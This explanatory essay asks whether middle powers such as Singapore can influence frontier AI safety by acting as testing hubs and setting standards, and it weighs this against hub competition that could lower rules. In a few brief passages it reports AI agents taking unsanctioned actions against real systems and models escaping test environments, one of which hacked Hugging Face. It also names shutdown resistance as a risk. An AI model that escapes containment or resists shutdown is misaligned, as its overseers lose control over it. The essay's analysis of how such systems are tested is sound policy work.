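# Can middle powers shape frontier AI safety by acting as hubs and setting standards?

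## Which places can set rules for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

As of December 2026, nearly all frontier AI development happens in two countries. Every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The United States also hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute. A single Taiwanese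 company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Harm from a failure would spread far beyond the places where developers are based, because a developer sells the same model, with any flaws from its training, across most of the world. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the example of sexual imagery of children: the developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, but people may generate it anywhere the model is available. They also list graver risks, including help towards biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability and systems that resist shutdown. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how leaps in AI models have made many governments far from California anxious about their cybersecurity.

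### Middle powers and hubs

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. For AI, the most useful definition is a state that hosts no frontier developer's headquarters but has influence as a market, a rule-maker or a partner. Schwab and colleagues use a similar definition. They rejected an older one that counted only the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. The older definition left out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the more demanding duties for AI providers.

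France and Canada are awkward cases for any such definition because they are home to Mistral AI and Cohere, which both train general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still count the two countries as middle powers because, by outside estimates, neither company had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026. A 2025 Californian law uses that threshold to define a frontier model. If either company passed it, its home country would have a frontier developer to regulate.

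Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014, and until recently it could fairly be described as a frontier developer that ran its research from London under American ownership. In August 2026, however, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had moved to a strategic chairman's role. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, names Koray Kavukcuoglu as the executive now in charge there. Google still calls London an important hub for its AI talent, and on the company's blog Alessi (2026), in *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*, announced a plan to buy another building. Britain therefore has the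 researchers and the offices, but the owner and now the senior decision-makers are in California. It counts as a middle power, though it has more of the AI industry to keep than most.

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, is on the list despite its size because it is rich and belongs to a region that tries to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, describes the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN as taking a non-aligned approach to the two countries' rivalry. Delaware is an American state subject to federal law, and is included only because it is the best-documented hub.

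A hub is a jurisdiction that attracts companies from elsewhere by offering a legal home, a market, a service or a reputation. It has power only while companies find it worth using, whereas a country that holds a chokepoint has power because it can refuse to supply something. The Netherlands, for example, holds a chokepoint through ASML, which makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require.

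### How a jurisdiction gets hold of a developer

Incorporation is the most abstract hold a place can have on a developer. Every company is formed under some jurisdiction's law, which sets what its directors owe and to whom. American companies can incorporate in any state, even one where they do no business (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, 2017), so a place as small as Delaware can write company law for firms whose staff have never been there.

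A state can also act on the people and machines within its borders. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Google had been told to halt work on data centres in Finland after clearing an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was complete. The dispute was not about AI safety, but a government that can halt construction on environmental grounds can in principle do so on safety grounds too.

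A place can also set rules for foreign developers that want to sell to its customers. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, can apply to any provider whose system affects the EU market, wherever the provider is based. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) links this broad reach to a wish to stop providers from avoiding the law.

Developers also need money and insurance, and whoever supplies these can set terms. A company that lists its shares on a demanding stock exchange accepts stricter reporting. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, observes in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) that firms use such listings to signal high standards. An exchange could ask for safety test results along with the accounts, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that has none.

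Finally, a developer may want someone credible to examine its model. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI, recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A developer that wants findings like these, or wants to tell customers that an outsider has examined its model, must accept at least some of the tester's methods.

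How much these holds matter depends on how easily a company can escape them. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) summarises an argument by the political economists Debora Spar and David Yoffie, who expect companies to push rules downwards under four conditions: the product or its main inputs are the same wherever they come from, rules differ a good deal between countries, little money is sunk in the present site, and moving costs little. AI models seem to meet the first condition, since a customer in Jakarta cannot tell from the answers where the developer trained the model. Whether the other three are met depends on the hold.

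Changing the state of incorporation within America mostly takes paperwork and votes. Changing testers is easier, and a developer can go without them where testing is voluntary. A company can choose its stock exchange freely until it lists, but changing it afterwards is costly. Insurance comes up for renewal. Staff are slower to move, although the Google case suggests that authority over them can move across the Atlantic while they stay where they are. A finished data centre cannot move, but the next one can be built elsewhere. Customers give a government the most lasting influence over a developer. Bradford points out that capital can leave when regulation becomes burdensome, whereas consumers stay where they are. A developer that objects to the rules of their government can avoid them only by giving up the sales.

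Small states can most plausibly offer developers a legal home, a listing or a test, but these are also what a company can most easily get elsewhere. The leverage that is hardest for developers to escape requires a large population of paying customers, which small states lack. The hub strategy therefore relies on developers wanting to stay.

### What a standard can require

A safety standard is a stated requirement or method for making an AI model safe or showing that it is safe. Standards differ in how strongly they bind companies. A company can drop a voluntary standard whenever it chooses and risks little more than embarrassment. Under a certified standard, an outsider checks the company or the model against a written text and can refuse or withdraw the certificate. The certificate is useful only if the outsider is competent, so many countries also accredit testing firms, which means formally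 recognising that they are competent to test. A legal duty applies whether or not the company agrees, and a public authority can punish a breach.

The EU combines voluntary and binding rules. Companies can choose whether to sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the AI Act's duties apply to them either way. The Act sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to have.

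Standards can also gain force without a parliamentary vote. The technical standards that accompany the AI Act will have quasi-legal status, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). One practitioner cited by Schwab and colleagues expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared tests and then market expectations that work much like regulation. A state that cannot pass laws binding on a Californian company has good reason to hope for this, since it could still write the tests.

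### Names for what happens when rules differ

Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity or a legal entity where the rules are lightest while still serving customers elsewhere. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), by the law professor Elizabeth Pollman on CLS Blue Sky Blog, defines it more broadly as any structuring of activity around gaps or differences in law. Murray's *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (2026) traces the term to debates about offshore finance and finds little agreement on its scope. AI companies also use the term. OpenAI has warned that arbitrage will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists among the industry's arguments against regulation. The warning may be true, but OpenAI has an interest in the outcome.

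If governments respond, they may start a race to the bottom, in which they lower their rules one after another to attract or keep companies, and all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen alone. The phrase comes from American company law. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary wrote of a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead", a line that Magnuson (2020) quotes in *The Race to the Middle*. Others reply that states race to the top. Magnuson notes that these writers disagree on whether the "top" means the strictest rules or the best ones. In AI safety the two could differ, since a demanding test may measure the wrong thing.

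David Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up* describes two opposite effects, the Delaware effect and the California effect. In the Delaware effect, as Mitchell's review of the book explains it, closer economic ties make countries compete for jobs by cutting consumer and environmental protection. Vogel took this idea from scholars of company law, but the California effect was his own contribution. In the California effect, exporters have to meet the strict rules of a rich market. Having paid to do so, they want the same rules at home, where making one version of the product is cheaper and rivals have not yet adapted. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, by Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, found evidence consistent with this in developing countries' car exports to places with stricter emission standards.

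In the Brussels effect, which Bradford named in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), companies follow a large market's rules worldwide because one version costs them less than several. Their home governments do not need to do anything. Bradford sets five conditions: a large consumer market, a state with the capacity to regulate, the political will to write strict rules, a target that cannot move away (consumers, as opposed to capital), and a product or practice that the company cannot sensibly divide by market.

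Singapore's market is too small to meet the first condition, however good its regulators are, and Britain's is much smaller than the EU's. Whether even the EU meets the fifth condition is disputed for AI. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which is cheap, so European rules need not spread to other markets. They also report the reply that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that nobody will want to build a separate model for each market.

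### The question and three answers

Can a middle power influence how safely foreign companies build frontier AI by becoming a place they want or need to use, and making safety standards a condition of using it?

One view is that a small state with a trusted testing service or a respected legal system can export its standards through the companies that come to use it. A second is that hubs compete for the same few clients, which lowers standards. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that when governments' rules differ, they risk both arbitrage and a market split into incompatible pieces. A third view is that Washington and Beijing decide, whatever other countries offer. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test the technology. The events of June 2026 lend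 this view some support. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries, and less than two weeks later the American government ordered it to cut off all foreign users. Washington later lifted the order.

These answers imply different outcomes. If the first is right, some developers should keep using a strict hub even when a laxer one is available, and change their practices because of the strict hub's rules. If the second is right, developers should leave, or the hub should soften its terms to keep them. If the third is right, a hub could prosper for years, until it asks for something that one of the two governments does not want to give.

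## The case that a small state can export AI safety standards

In 2026 two funders, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Their call for proposals, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, is based on a forecast that within a decade, and perhaps much sooner, somebody will build AI that can take over AI research, almost certainly in the United States or China. The funders deny that this makes everyone else "a bystander". They want other states to use their chip suppliers, capital, customers, diplomats and skilled people as leverage.

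A small state could most plausibly take two roles on the funders' list, those of "independent third-party evaluators and neutral parties for agreement verification", because neither needs a large market. An evaluator examines a model and reports what it can do. A verifier checks that the parties to an agreement, such as the United States and China, are keeping it. The funders cite three examples as evidence that middle powers can matter: the EU's binding rules for frontier companies, Britain's AI safety institute, which other countries copied, and the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere drew up together. Britain's institute and the Singapore Consensus had no legal force. But Anton Leicht, one of the call's advisers, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that attempts to influence AI development from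 outside are faltering.

Singapore's government makes a commercial version of the same case. It wants the country to be "a trusted hub to develop, test and deploy AI solutions", according to Singapore EDB's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). It writes guidance with companies instead of imposing rules on them. More than fifty organisations, including Google and Amazon's cloud business, contributed to the latest version of its framework for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf).

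Two ministers have explained why they think trust will attract business. Tan Kiat How compared AI to finance in a speech reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026). He said Singapore became a financial centre without a large domestic market because companies and investors from elsewhere could operate there with confidence. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo prefers the comparison with civil aviation. She argues that neither passengers nor crew would board without the thousands of standards for building aircraft, servicing them and managing airports.

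Both ministers were talking mainly about using AI well. Tan wants Singapore to be "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic and social value, which is quite different from setting rules for how companies like OpenAI train their models. Zac Richardson and Miro Plueckebaum of the Singapore AI Safety Hub make a bolder claim in *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* (2026). They argue that the world could slow AI development in a coordinated way, but only with ways of checking compliance that all sides trust, and they think Singapore is in a "unique position" to help create these.

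### From a test to a rule

The phrase "convergence through practice", which Schwab and colleagues quote, comes from Cyrus Hodes, founder of AI Safety Connect. If voluntary commitments do become market expectations, as the phrase implies, governments need not agree on a treaty first. Hodes does not assume this will succeed, and in a July 2026 essay that Thakur (2026) posted as *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, he asks whether the recent summits and declarations are producing anything durable, or whether rivalry between the great powers is emptying them of substance.

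Suppose Singapore wants to use a test to influence whether AI agents stay inside the computer environments where their developers put them. Developers have reason to care. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing code. Meta disclosed a similar failure in August, and Anthropic disclosed four in September, Lee reports.

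Singapore would begin by hiring a few people who can design such a test. These people can also earn a great deal at the companies whose models they would test, so the state has to offer something the companies cannot, perhaps public standing or the chance to examine several developers' models. Developers can unintentionally block this step by recruiting the same people.

The team then has to build a test that gives developers new information, or one whose results outsiders will believe when they would not believe the developer. The science may not be ready for this. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* points out that a model's performance changes with further training, the tools it can use and the wording of its instructions, which makes results hard to interpret and later results hard to predict. If an agent stays contained in Singapore's test but escapes from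 a customer's network a month later, the test has done harm, because people relied on it.

The case also depends on developers submitting their models voluntarily. They will do so only if they expect the flaws found or the credibility gained to outweigh the risk of leaked secrets and bad publicity. This sometimes happens. Chatham House reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Mythos model while it was still too dangerous for general release, and in April 2026 published the model's results in simulated cyberattacks. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they favour placing outside auditors inside their companies, which suggests that some developers want outside testing.

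A developer can still refuse testing or give testers access to only part of a system. Outside evaluators already work under such limits, and Coefficient Giving expects tighter security to make access harder. The developer's own government can also stop the test. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the June 2026 order against Anthropic had a wider effect than its terms required, because the company could not check nationality in real time and suspended the models for all users. As written, such an order would also shut out Singapore's testers.

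If a few developers do take the test, other governments must decide whether to use it. Adopting an existing test is easier than inventing one, and they can do so without copying Singapore's law. The Bennett School (2026), at Cambridge, calls this "functional equivalence", meaning that governments ask whether a partner's mechanism gives the same protection instead of demanding that its rules match their own. Tan similarly asks for common ground on evaluation and incident reporting without asking every country to regulate in the same way.

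Rival camps show some interest in common ground. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and a dozen American state legislatures are debating thresholds and reporting rules, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. But none of them has to adopt Singapore's test. The obvious obstacle is a larger state, or group of states, with its own test. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked G7 leaders for an American-led coalition to set AI standards, PYMNTS reports in *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency to gather states around common guardrails, though Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it needs the United States and China on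 board.

Then buyers have to ask for the result. A bank choosing between two agents might prefer the one that has passed, and an insurer might charge less to cover it if tested agents cause fewer losses. Public buyers are the easiest to influence, since a government can start with its own contracts. Something like this demand is already visible in payments, where Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working with Singapore's central bank on common ways to identify and trust AI agents across their networks. Ant belongs to a Chinese group and the other two are American, so the example fits Singapore's pitch. The idea could also fail because buyers don't care about testing. If one model is far better than its rivals, most customers will probably take it untested.

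Finally, a law refers to the test. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that standards are mostly voluntary, but their criteria and processes become binding once policymakers cite them in regulation. A possible example is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency. Developers use the framework to describe how they manage risks, and Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* treats it as a "hook" that can connect to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

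A European regulation could cite a Singaporean test, and developers would then follow the test to keep their European customers. A small state could therefore export its standards without meeting Bradford's condition of a large consumer market, by supplying the method and relying on a larger market to enforce it. However, legislators can cite their own standards body instead, and the EU has asked its own, CEN-CENELEC, to write the standards behind the AI Act.

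If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would succeed about one time in four. Supporters can fairly reply that the early steps are useful by themselves. A developer that learns in Singapore how its agent escapes can fix the fault even if no parliament ever hears of it.

### Why being small might help

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, that verification would let each government keep a shared commitment with more confidence that the other was keeping it too. But American and Chinese officials have good reason to distrust each other's inspectors. A small state with no frontier developer could be a more neutral inspector, because it has no national champion to protect and neither power would need to fear that it would use what it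 learned to overtake them.

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that research on the US-China rivalry focuses on the superpowers and overlooks "technological swing states." Singapore has some claim to being one. Tencent and Ant contributed case studies to its agent framework alongside Google, and the Singapore Consensus drew scientists from both countries.

Neutrality is in some tension with other parts of the case, though. The Astralis call says AI will probably be safer if "a wider range of democratic countries" shapes it, and most of the countries it lists are American allies. Beijing might accept Singapore as a referee but refuse Britain, whose institute has the better-known testing record. OpenAI has also committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry, so a Chinese developer might reasonably ask whether Singapore's government would let its testers embarrass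 the company.

It is easier to show that a small state can move quickly. Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and had revised it by May, while the international standards bodies ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years. The comparison somewhat favors Singapore, since voluntary guidance is much easier to rewrite than a text on which dozens of national delegations vote, though part of Singapore's advantage is that few people have to agree.

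A small hub also has more to lose from a bad certificate than a large country, which companies will still deal with because they need its customers. If Singapore certifies an agent that then empties its users' accounts, the damage could spread to Singapore's standing in finance, which depends on the same reputation. This risk can keep a small regulator honest only if the people who rely on its certificates can find out when one was wrong, and if losing their trust would hurt the regulator more than upsetting the companies it tests.

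### What the safety institutes were supposed to do

The idea that government AI testers could contribute to international standards predates the 2026 funding call. When *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* appeared in 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had AI safety institutes. The paper gives three reasons for involving them: they have technical staff and are part of government, they already work with one another, and they can bring their country's researchers and companies into the discussion. The established standards bodies had focused on terminology and general AI standards and had done little on frontier safety. They also sell most of their texts, whereas a public institute does not need the royalties.

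The paper proposes three groupings and rates each on speed of response, legitimacy in the eyes of others, and expertise. A group of like-minded countries would be fast and expert but would have low legitimacy. A group with membership as broad as that of the ISO and IEC committee on AI would have high legitimacy but be slow and less expert. A group containing both the United States and China falls between the two on speed and legitimacy, and suits standards that build mutual trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. By the same reasoning, a single small state would be the fastest but would have the hardest time persuading others to adopt its test.

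The paper made a proposal, and it acknowledged that the institutes' role in standard-setting had so far been "fairly limited". Since then, the best-known institutes have built their reputations on testing models. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States, a superpower rather than a middle power, renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The shift towards testing is consistent with the 2024 argument, which treats evaluations as a source of the knowledge that standards need. But the institutes have left it to others, or to a later date, to turn useful tests into standards that other countries adopt.

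### What has to be true

The case stands on six premises, which the history of other hubs and the record in AI can test.

1. Developers go on submitting models to a test they are free to refuse, even after a result that embarrasses them.
2. They change something because of the result, such as the training, the safeguards or the release date. A new paragraph in the published documentation would not count.
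3. Companies stay with a strict hub when a laxer one offers much the same service.
4. Other governments and large buyers adopt the small state's test, or accept its results, when they could write their own.
5. American and Chinese developers both accept the same tester. Without this a small state could still evaluate American models, but it could not verify an agreement between the two countries.
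6. Washington and Beijing continue to allow the tester access when it asks for something, or finds something, that they do not like.

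## The case that competition between hubs lowers standards

In *Offshore* (2023), Brian Nussbaum of the University at Albany, a former intelligence analyst, argues that effective AI regulation will produce an offshore AI industry much like the one that launders money and hides wealth from tax collectors. If he is right, enough companies will move to lax jurisdictions to undermine the rules of strict ones.

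Nussbaum's example is a firm that wants to sell election misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, which the firm's home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda could license the model from a firm in Ireland, buy training data from a country with weak privacy law, lease a data centre in Brazil and send the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Each government would see only one piece of the business, and that piece might be legal. Money and software both cross borders quickly and are hard to seize, so investigating either requires help from several countries. Shipowners already escape safety and labour rules by registering in places like Panama and Liberia, even though ships are huge and easy to track, and Nussbaum expects software to be harder to track. Some havens could be inside the United States, where people already incorporate in Delaware, set up trusts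 in South Dakota and use Wyoming to avoid tax.

The comparison fits the misuse of AI better than the building of frontier models. A firm selling misinformation wants to hide who runs it, whereas OpenAI wants businesses to sign contracts with it by name. Nussbaum noted in 2023 that the most effective systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, but he expected models to get smaller and cheaper and to reach less careful organisations. If he is right, the offshore industry would probably consist of people running cheap models with the protections removed, and include few frontier developers. He proposes borrowing remedies from the fight against money laundering. Governments would make big technology companies police their customers, as banks must, and would set up cross-border task forces. He admits that this may not work very well, since plenty of dirty money still gets through.

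Tshilidzi Marwala is more concerned with developers. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026), he argues that a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move its work elsewhere, so that avoiding safety rules "becomes a competitive edge". A lax host would then put pressure even on companies that never use it, because they would have to compete with those that do. But Marwala points out that large multinationals can afford lawyers for dozens of regimes and start-ups cannot. His argument is therefore weaker for frontier AI, whose developers are among the companies best able to comply without moving.

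### Regulation as a game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the same problem as a game between governments and companies. A government moves first by deciding whether to regulate. If it does, it usually starts with rules for conduct on its own territory, where it has police and courts and can find violations easily.

The company then complies, evades the rule or leaves the market. The three scholars use "evasion" to mean regulatory arbitrage. This is much easier for a digital service than for a carmaker, because cars built abroad have to come back through a port, where officials can seize them. Google scanned the books for its Books search in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence in copyright law. Europeans could use the service, but the copying that might have broken European law had happened outside Europe. AI developers may be able to do something similar.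 The EU's AI Act requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training done elsewhere.

The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its rules to conduct abroad. In 2018, after an American court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it. The AI Act covered foreign providers from the start.

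Within one country, the game can end in four ways. The government may never regulate, perhaps because it thinks chasing evaders would not be worth it. Companies may all comply. Some may comply while others evade, and the government tolerates this. Or companies may withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China. Apple and Meta have also kept some AI models out of Europe. Fritz and Giardini, who counted more than 450 policy and enforcement steps aimed at AI providers in a single year, worry that firms will leave whole markets to avoid dealing with differences between countries' rules.

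Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, even among digital firms. Companies expect the government to extend its rules to them if they relocate, so they have little reason to pay for the move.

Competition between hubs begins when a second government stands to gain from hosting the company. The company can share what it saves with its host, for example through jobs and exports, which encourages the host to keep its rules light. The paper's main example is Ireland, which sold itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base inside the EU while other member states bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. In a shorter account of the same research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of European data protection law. That law applies across the EU, so a hub can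 apparently lower standards through weak enforcement alone.

With many governments playing, the game again has four possible endings:

- Countries keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage.
- They harmonise their rules, as competition authorities partly did for mergers.
- The Brussels effect prevails, as it did when Apple adopted USB-C charging ports worldwide after the EU required them.
- Each country insists on its own rules whatever the cost, and companies build separate products or leave.

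For AI, the three scholars mostly expect the last of these, with some cooperation inside blocs of friendly countries. They treat a race to the bottom as a danger along the way rather than their main forecast. It could happen if companies manage to play governments off against each other, and the scholars see signs of this in the campaigns against privacy rules and AI safety laws.

### A model of two hubs

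A small model shows when the danger is real. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a developer could save $300 million a year by moving to a lax hub, after paying the hub's fees. Moving would cost $100 million. But a large market such as the EU might respond by shutting the developer out, which would cost it $4 billion. Counting only the first year, the developer should move if

saving − moving cost > chance of exclusion × loss from exclusion.

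The left side is $200 million, or 5% of $4 billion, so the developer moves only if it estimates the chance of exclusion at less than 5%. If the saving and the risk both recur for five years, the moving cost matters less and the threshold rises to 7%.

Suppose the hub collects $50 million a year in fees, and its lax rules add $500 million a year to the expected global harm from the developer's models. Most of the victims live elsewhere, so the hub bears only 2% of the harm, or $10 million. It gains $40 million a year on balance and lets the developer in. Leaving aside the cost of the move, the hub and the developer together gain $340 million a year, while everyone else loses $490 million. The hub would turn the developer away only if the added harm exceeded $2.5 billion a year.

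Now a second hub offers the same rules for $30 million. The first hub could match this by cutting its fee, which would cost it $20 million a year, or by dropping a safety test that costs the developer $20 million a year. If that test prevents $200 million of expected harm, dropping it costs the hub only its 2% share of that harm, $4 million, so the hub does much better by dropping the test. The second hub can then respond in the same way. This stops only when each remaining test prevents more than fifty times as much harm as it costs the developer.

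A hub with no rivals is similarly tempted, because it could charge the developer more if it dropped the test. But if it has scruples or a reputation to protect, it can keep the test without losing its client. Once it has a rival, it must accept lower fees to keep both the test and the client, and it can do this for only a few rounds.

More reliable exclusion by the large market changes the result far more than anything the hubs do. The table shows the developer's gain from moving, after subtracting the $100 million moving cost, for three hubs.

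| Hub | Yearly saving | Chance of exclusion | Expected loss | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax, and the large market rarely acts | $300m | 2% | $80m | $120m |
| Lax, and the large market often acts | $300m | 20% | $800m | −$600m |
| Strict, with tests the large market accepts | $150m | 1% | $40m | $10m |

In the second row, no plausible relaxation would attract the developer, since it would have to save the developer more than $900 million a year. In the third row, a strict hub attracts the developer because its tests make exclusion less likely. Hubs would then compete to have the tests that Brussels trusts most. Marwala's proposed "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trained and tested a model, would encourage this kind of competition if governments required them for market access.

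Whether a country can deter the move depends on how much the developer has at stake there, as well as how likely the country is to exclude it. The developer gains $200 million by moving, so a country where it has only $150 million at stake cannot deter the move even if exclusion is certain. Several such countries could deter it by acting together.

The model probably overstates how much a developer can save by moving, because a move only avoids rules that depend on where the company or its data centres are. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that California's AI laws apply according to where the user is, so a company registered in London or Tokyo has to follow them too. Taxes on data centres do depend on location, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that without coordination, mobile firms may shift where they train and run their models. Whether a frontier developer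 could do this is a separate question.

The 2% share is also a guess, and it leaves out the risk to Singapore's standing in finance. Suppose a scandal would cost its financial sector $5 billion, and lax AI rules raised the chance of one by two percentage points each year. The expected annual loss would be $100 million, twice the fee. Singapore would then stay strict, but a place with no financial centre might not. If so, the undercutting is likely to come from jurisdictions with little business to lose. Their certificates would impress few customers, so they would have to attract developers with the savings alone.

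### The view that competition is healthy

Some people want governments to compete in this way. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* compares governments to restaurants, arguing that a Burger King across the street does more to make a McDonald's serve you well than an inspector with a clipboard does. It approvingly calls Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Regulatory Competition* makes the general argument that rivalry between jurisdictions can bring in business and make rules cheaper and more efficient. Danny Tobey, who heads the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, compares heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells somewhere else.

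They have a point about bad rules. Governments do write expensive safety requirements that protect nobody, and they are slow to repeal them. A company's threat to leave may be the only thing that gets an official to reconsider one. If the $20 million test in the model prevented only $5 million of harm, the world would be better off without the test.

The hub would drop the test whether it is nearly useless or valuable, because the hub's share of the harm is $100,000 in the first case and $4 million in the second, both well below $20 million. In the restaurant comparison the customer eats the meal, but a hub's customer is the developer, and other people bear most of the harm if the rules are bad. Environmental law has the same difficulty when pollution drifts across a border. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued that competition among American states would probably fail badly if the federal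 government repealed its minimum environmental standards. Competition between hubs might well be healthy above a similar minimum, but there is no world government to set one, so large markets would have to do it by refusing entry.

The four countries are also weaker examples than the phrase "flags of convenience" suggests. The article recommends them mostly for low taxes, quick incorporation and research grants. Estonia is in the EU, so the AI Act applies there as it does in France, and a start-up that moves to Tallinn for the tax rate does not avoid any safety tests.

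Companies may not want the lightest rules. Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, describes AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation and now call his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden proposed. Magnuson gives reasons why competing American states might settle on moderate rules. Companies like regimes they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke Congress. Similarly, a hub with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke the EU.

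### How to recognise a race

Light rules alone do not prove a regulatory race. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, company law and banking. By their definition, a race requires that firms move across borders because of differences in regulation and that governments shape their rules to influence those moves. They found the two together only in rare circumstances. More often, domestic politics produced a patchwork of different rules, and firms and people sorted themselves among places. Where rules did become more alike, governments had usually harmonised them on purpose or copied each other.

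Several recent cases in AI that look like a race to lower standards may have other causes. Britain has repeatedly delayed a law on AI safety. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports a warning from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, that the delay might be an attempt to align with the Trump administration. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* mentions a wish to avoid tariffs. Neither explanation involves losing developers to another hub such as Singapore. Washington has also pressed other governments directly. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reports that the American technology adviser Michael Kratsios did so at the G20 in 2026. A state that gives in to this pressure ends up with the same light rules as one competing for business, but stricter rules in other hubs would not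 lead it to tighten its own.

The United States is a less clear case. Lancieri and colleagues see Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several of Biden's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move there, but most frontier developers were already there. Abiri argues that governments drop safeguards because they fear falling behind a rival power, so they may do it even if no company threatens to leave.

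Hubs can also compete for a developer without lowering standards. In June 2026, after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Proell, wrote a letter urging the EU to consider hosting the company. In the letter, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), he offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values, but not lighter rules.

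Better evidence of a race would be a hub dropping a safety requirement soon after a rival does, with officials saying in documents or interviews that they feared losing a particular company. The evidence would be stronger if the hub restored the requirement after the rival did, since a government that simply dislikes regulation would not. It would also help to compare states that court developers with similar states that do not. That comparison should cover enforcement as well as the text of the law, because the Irish case suggests that enforcement may weaken before the law does.

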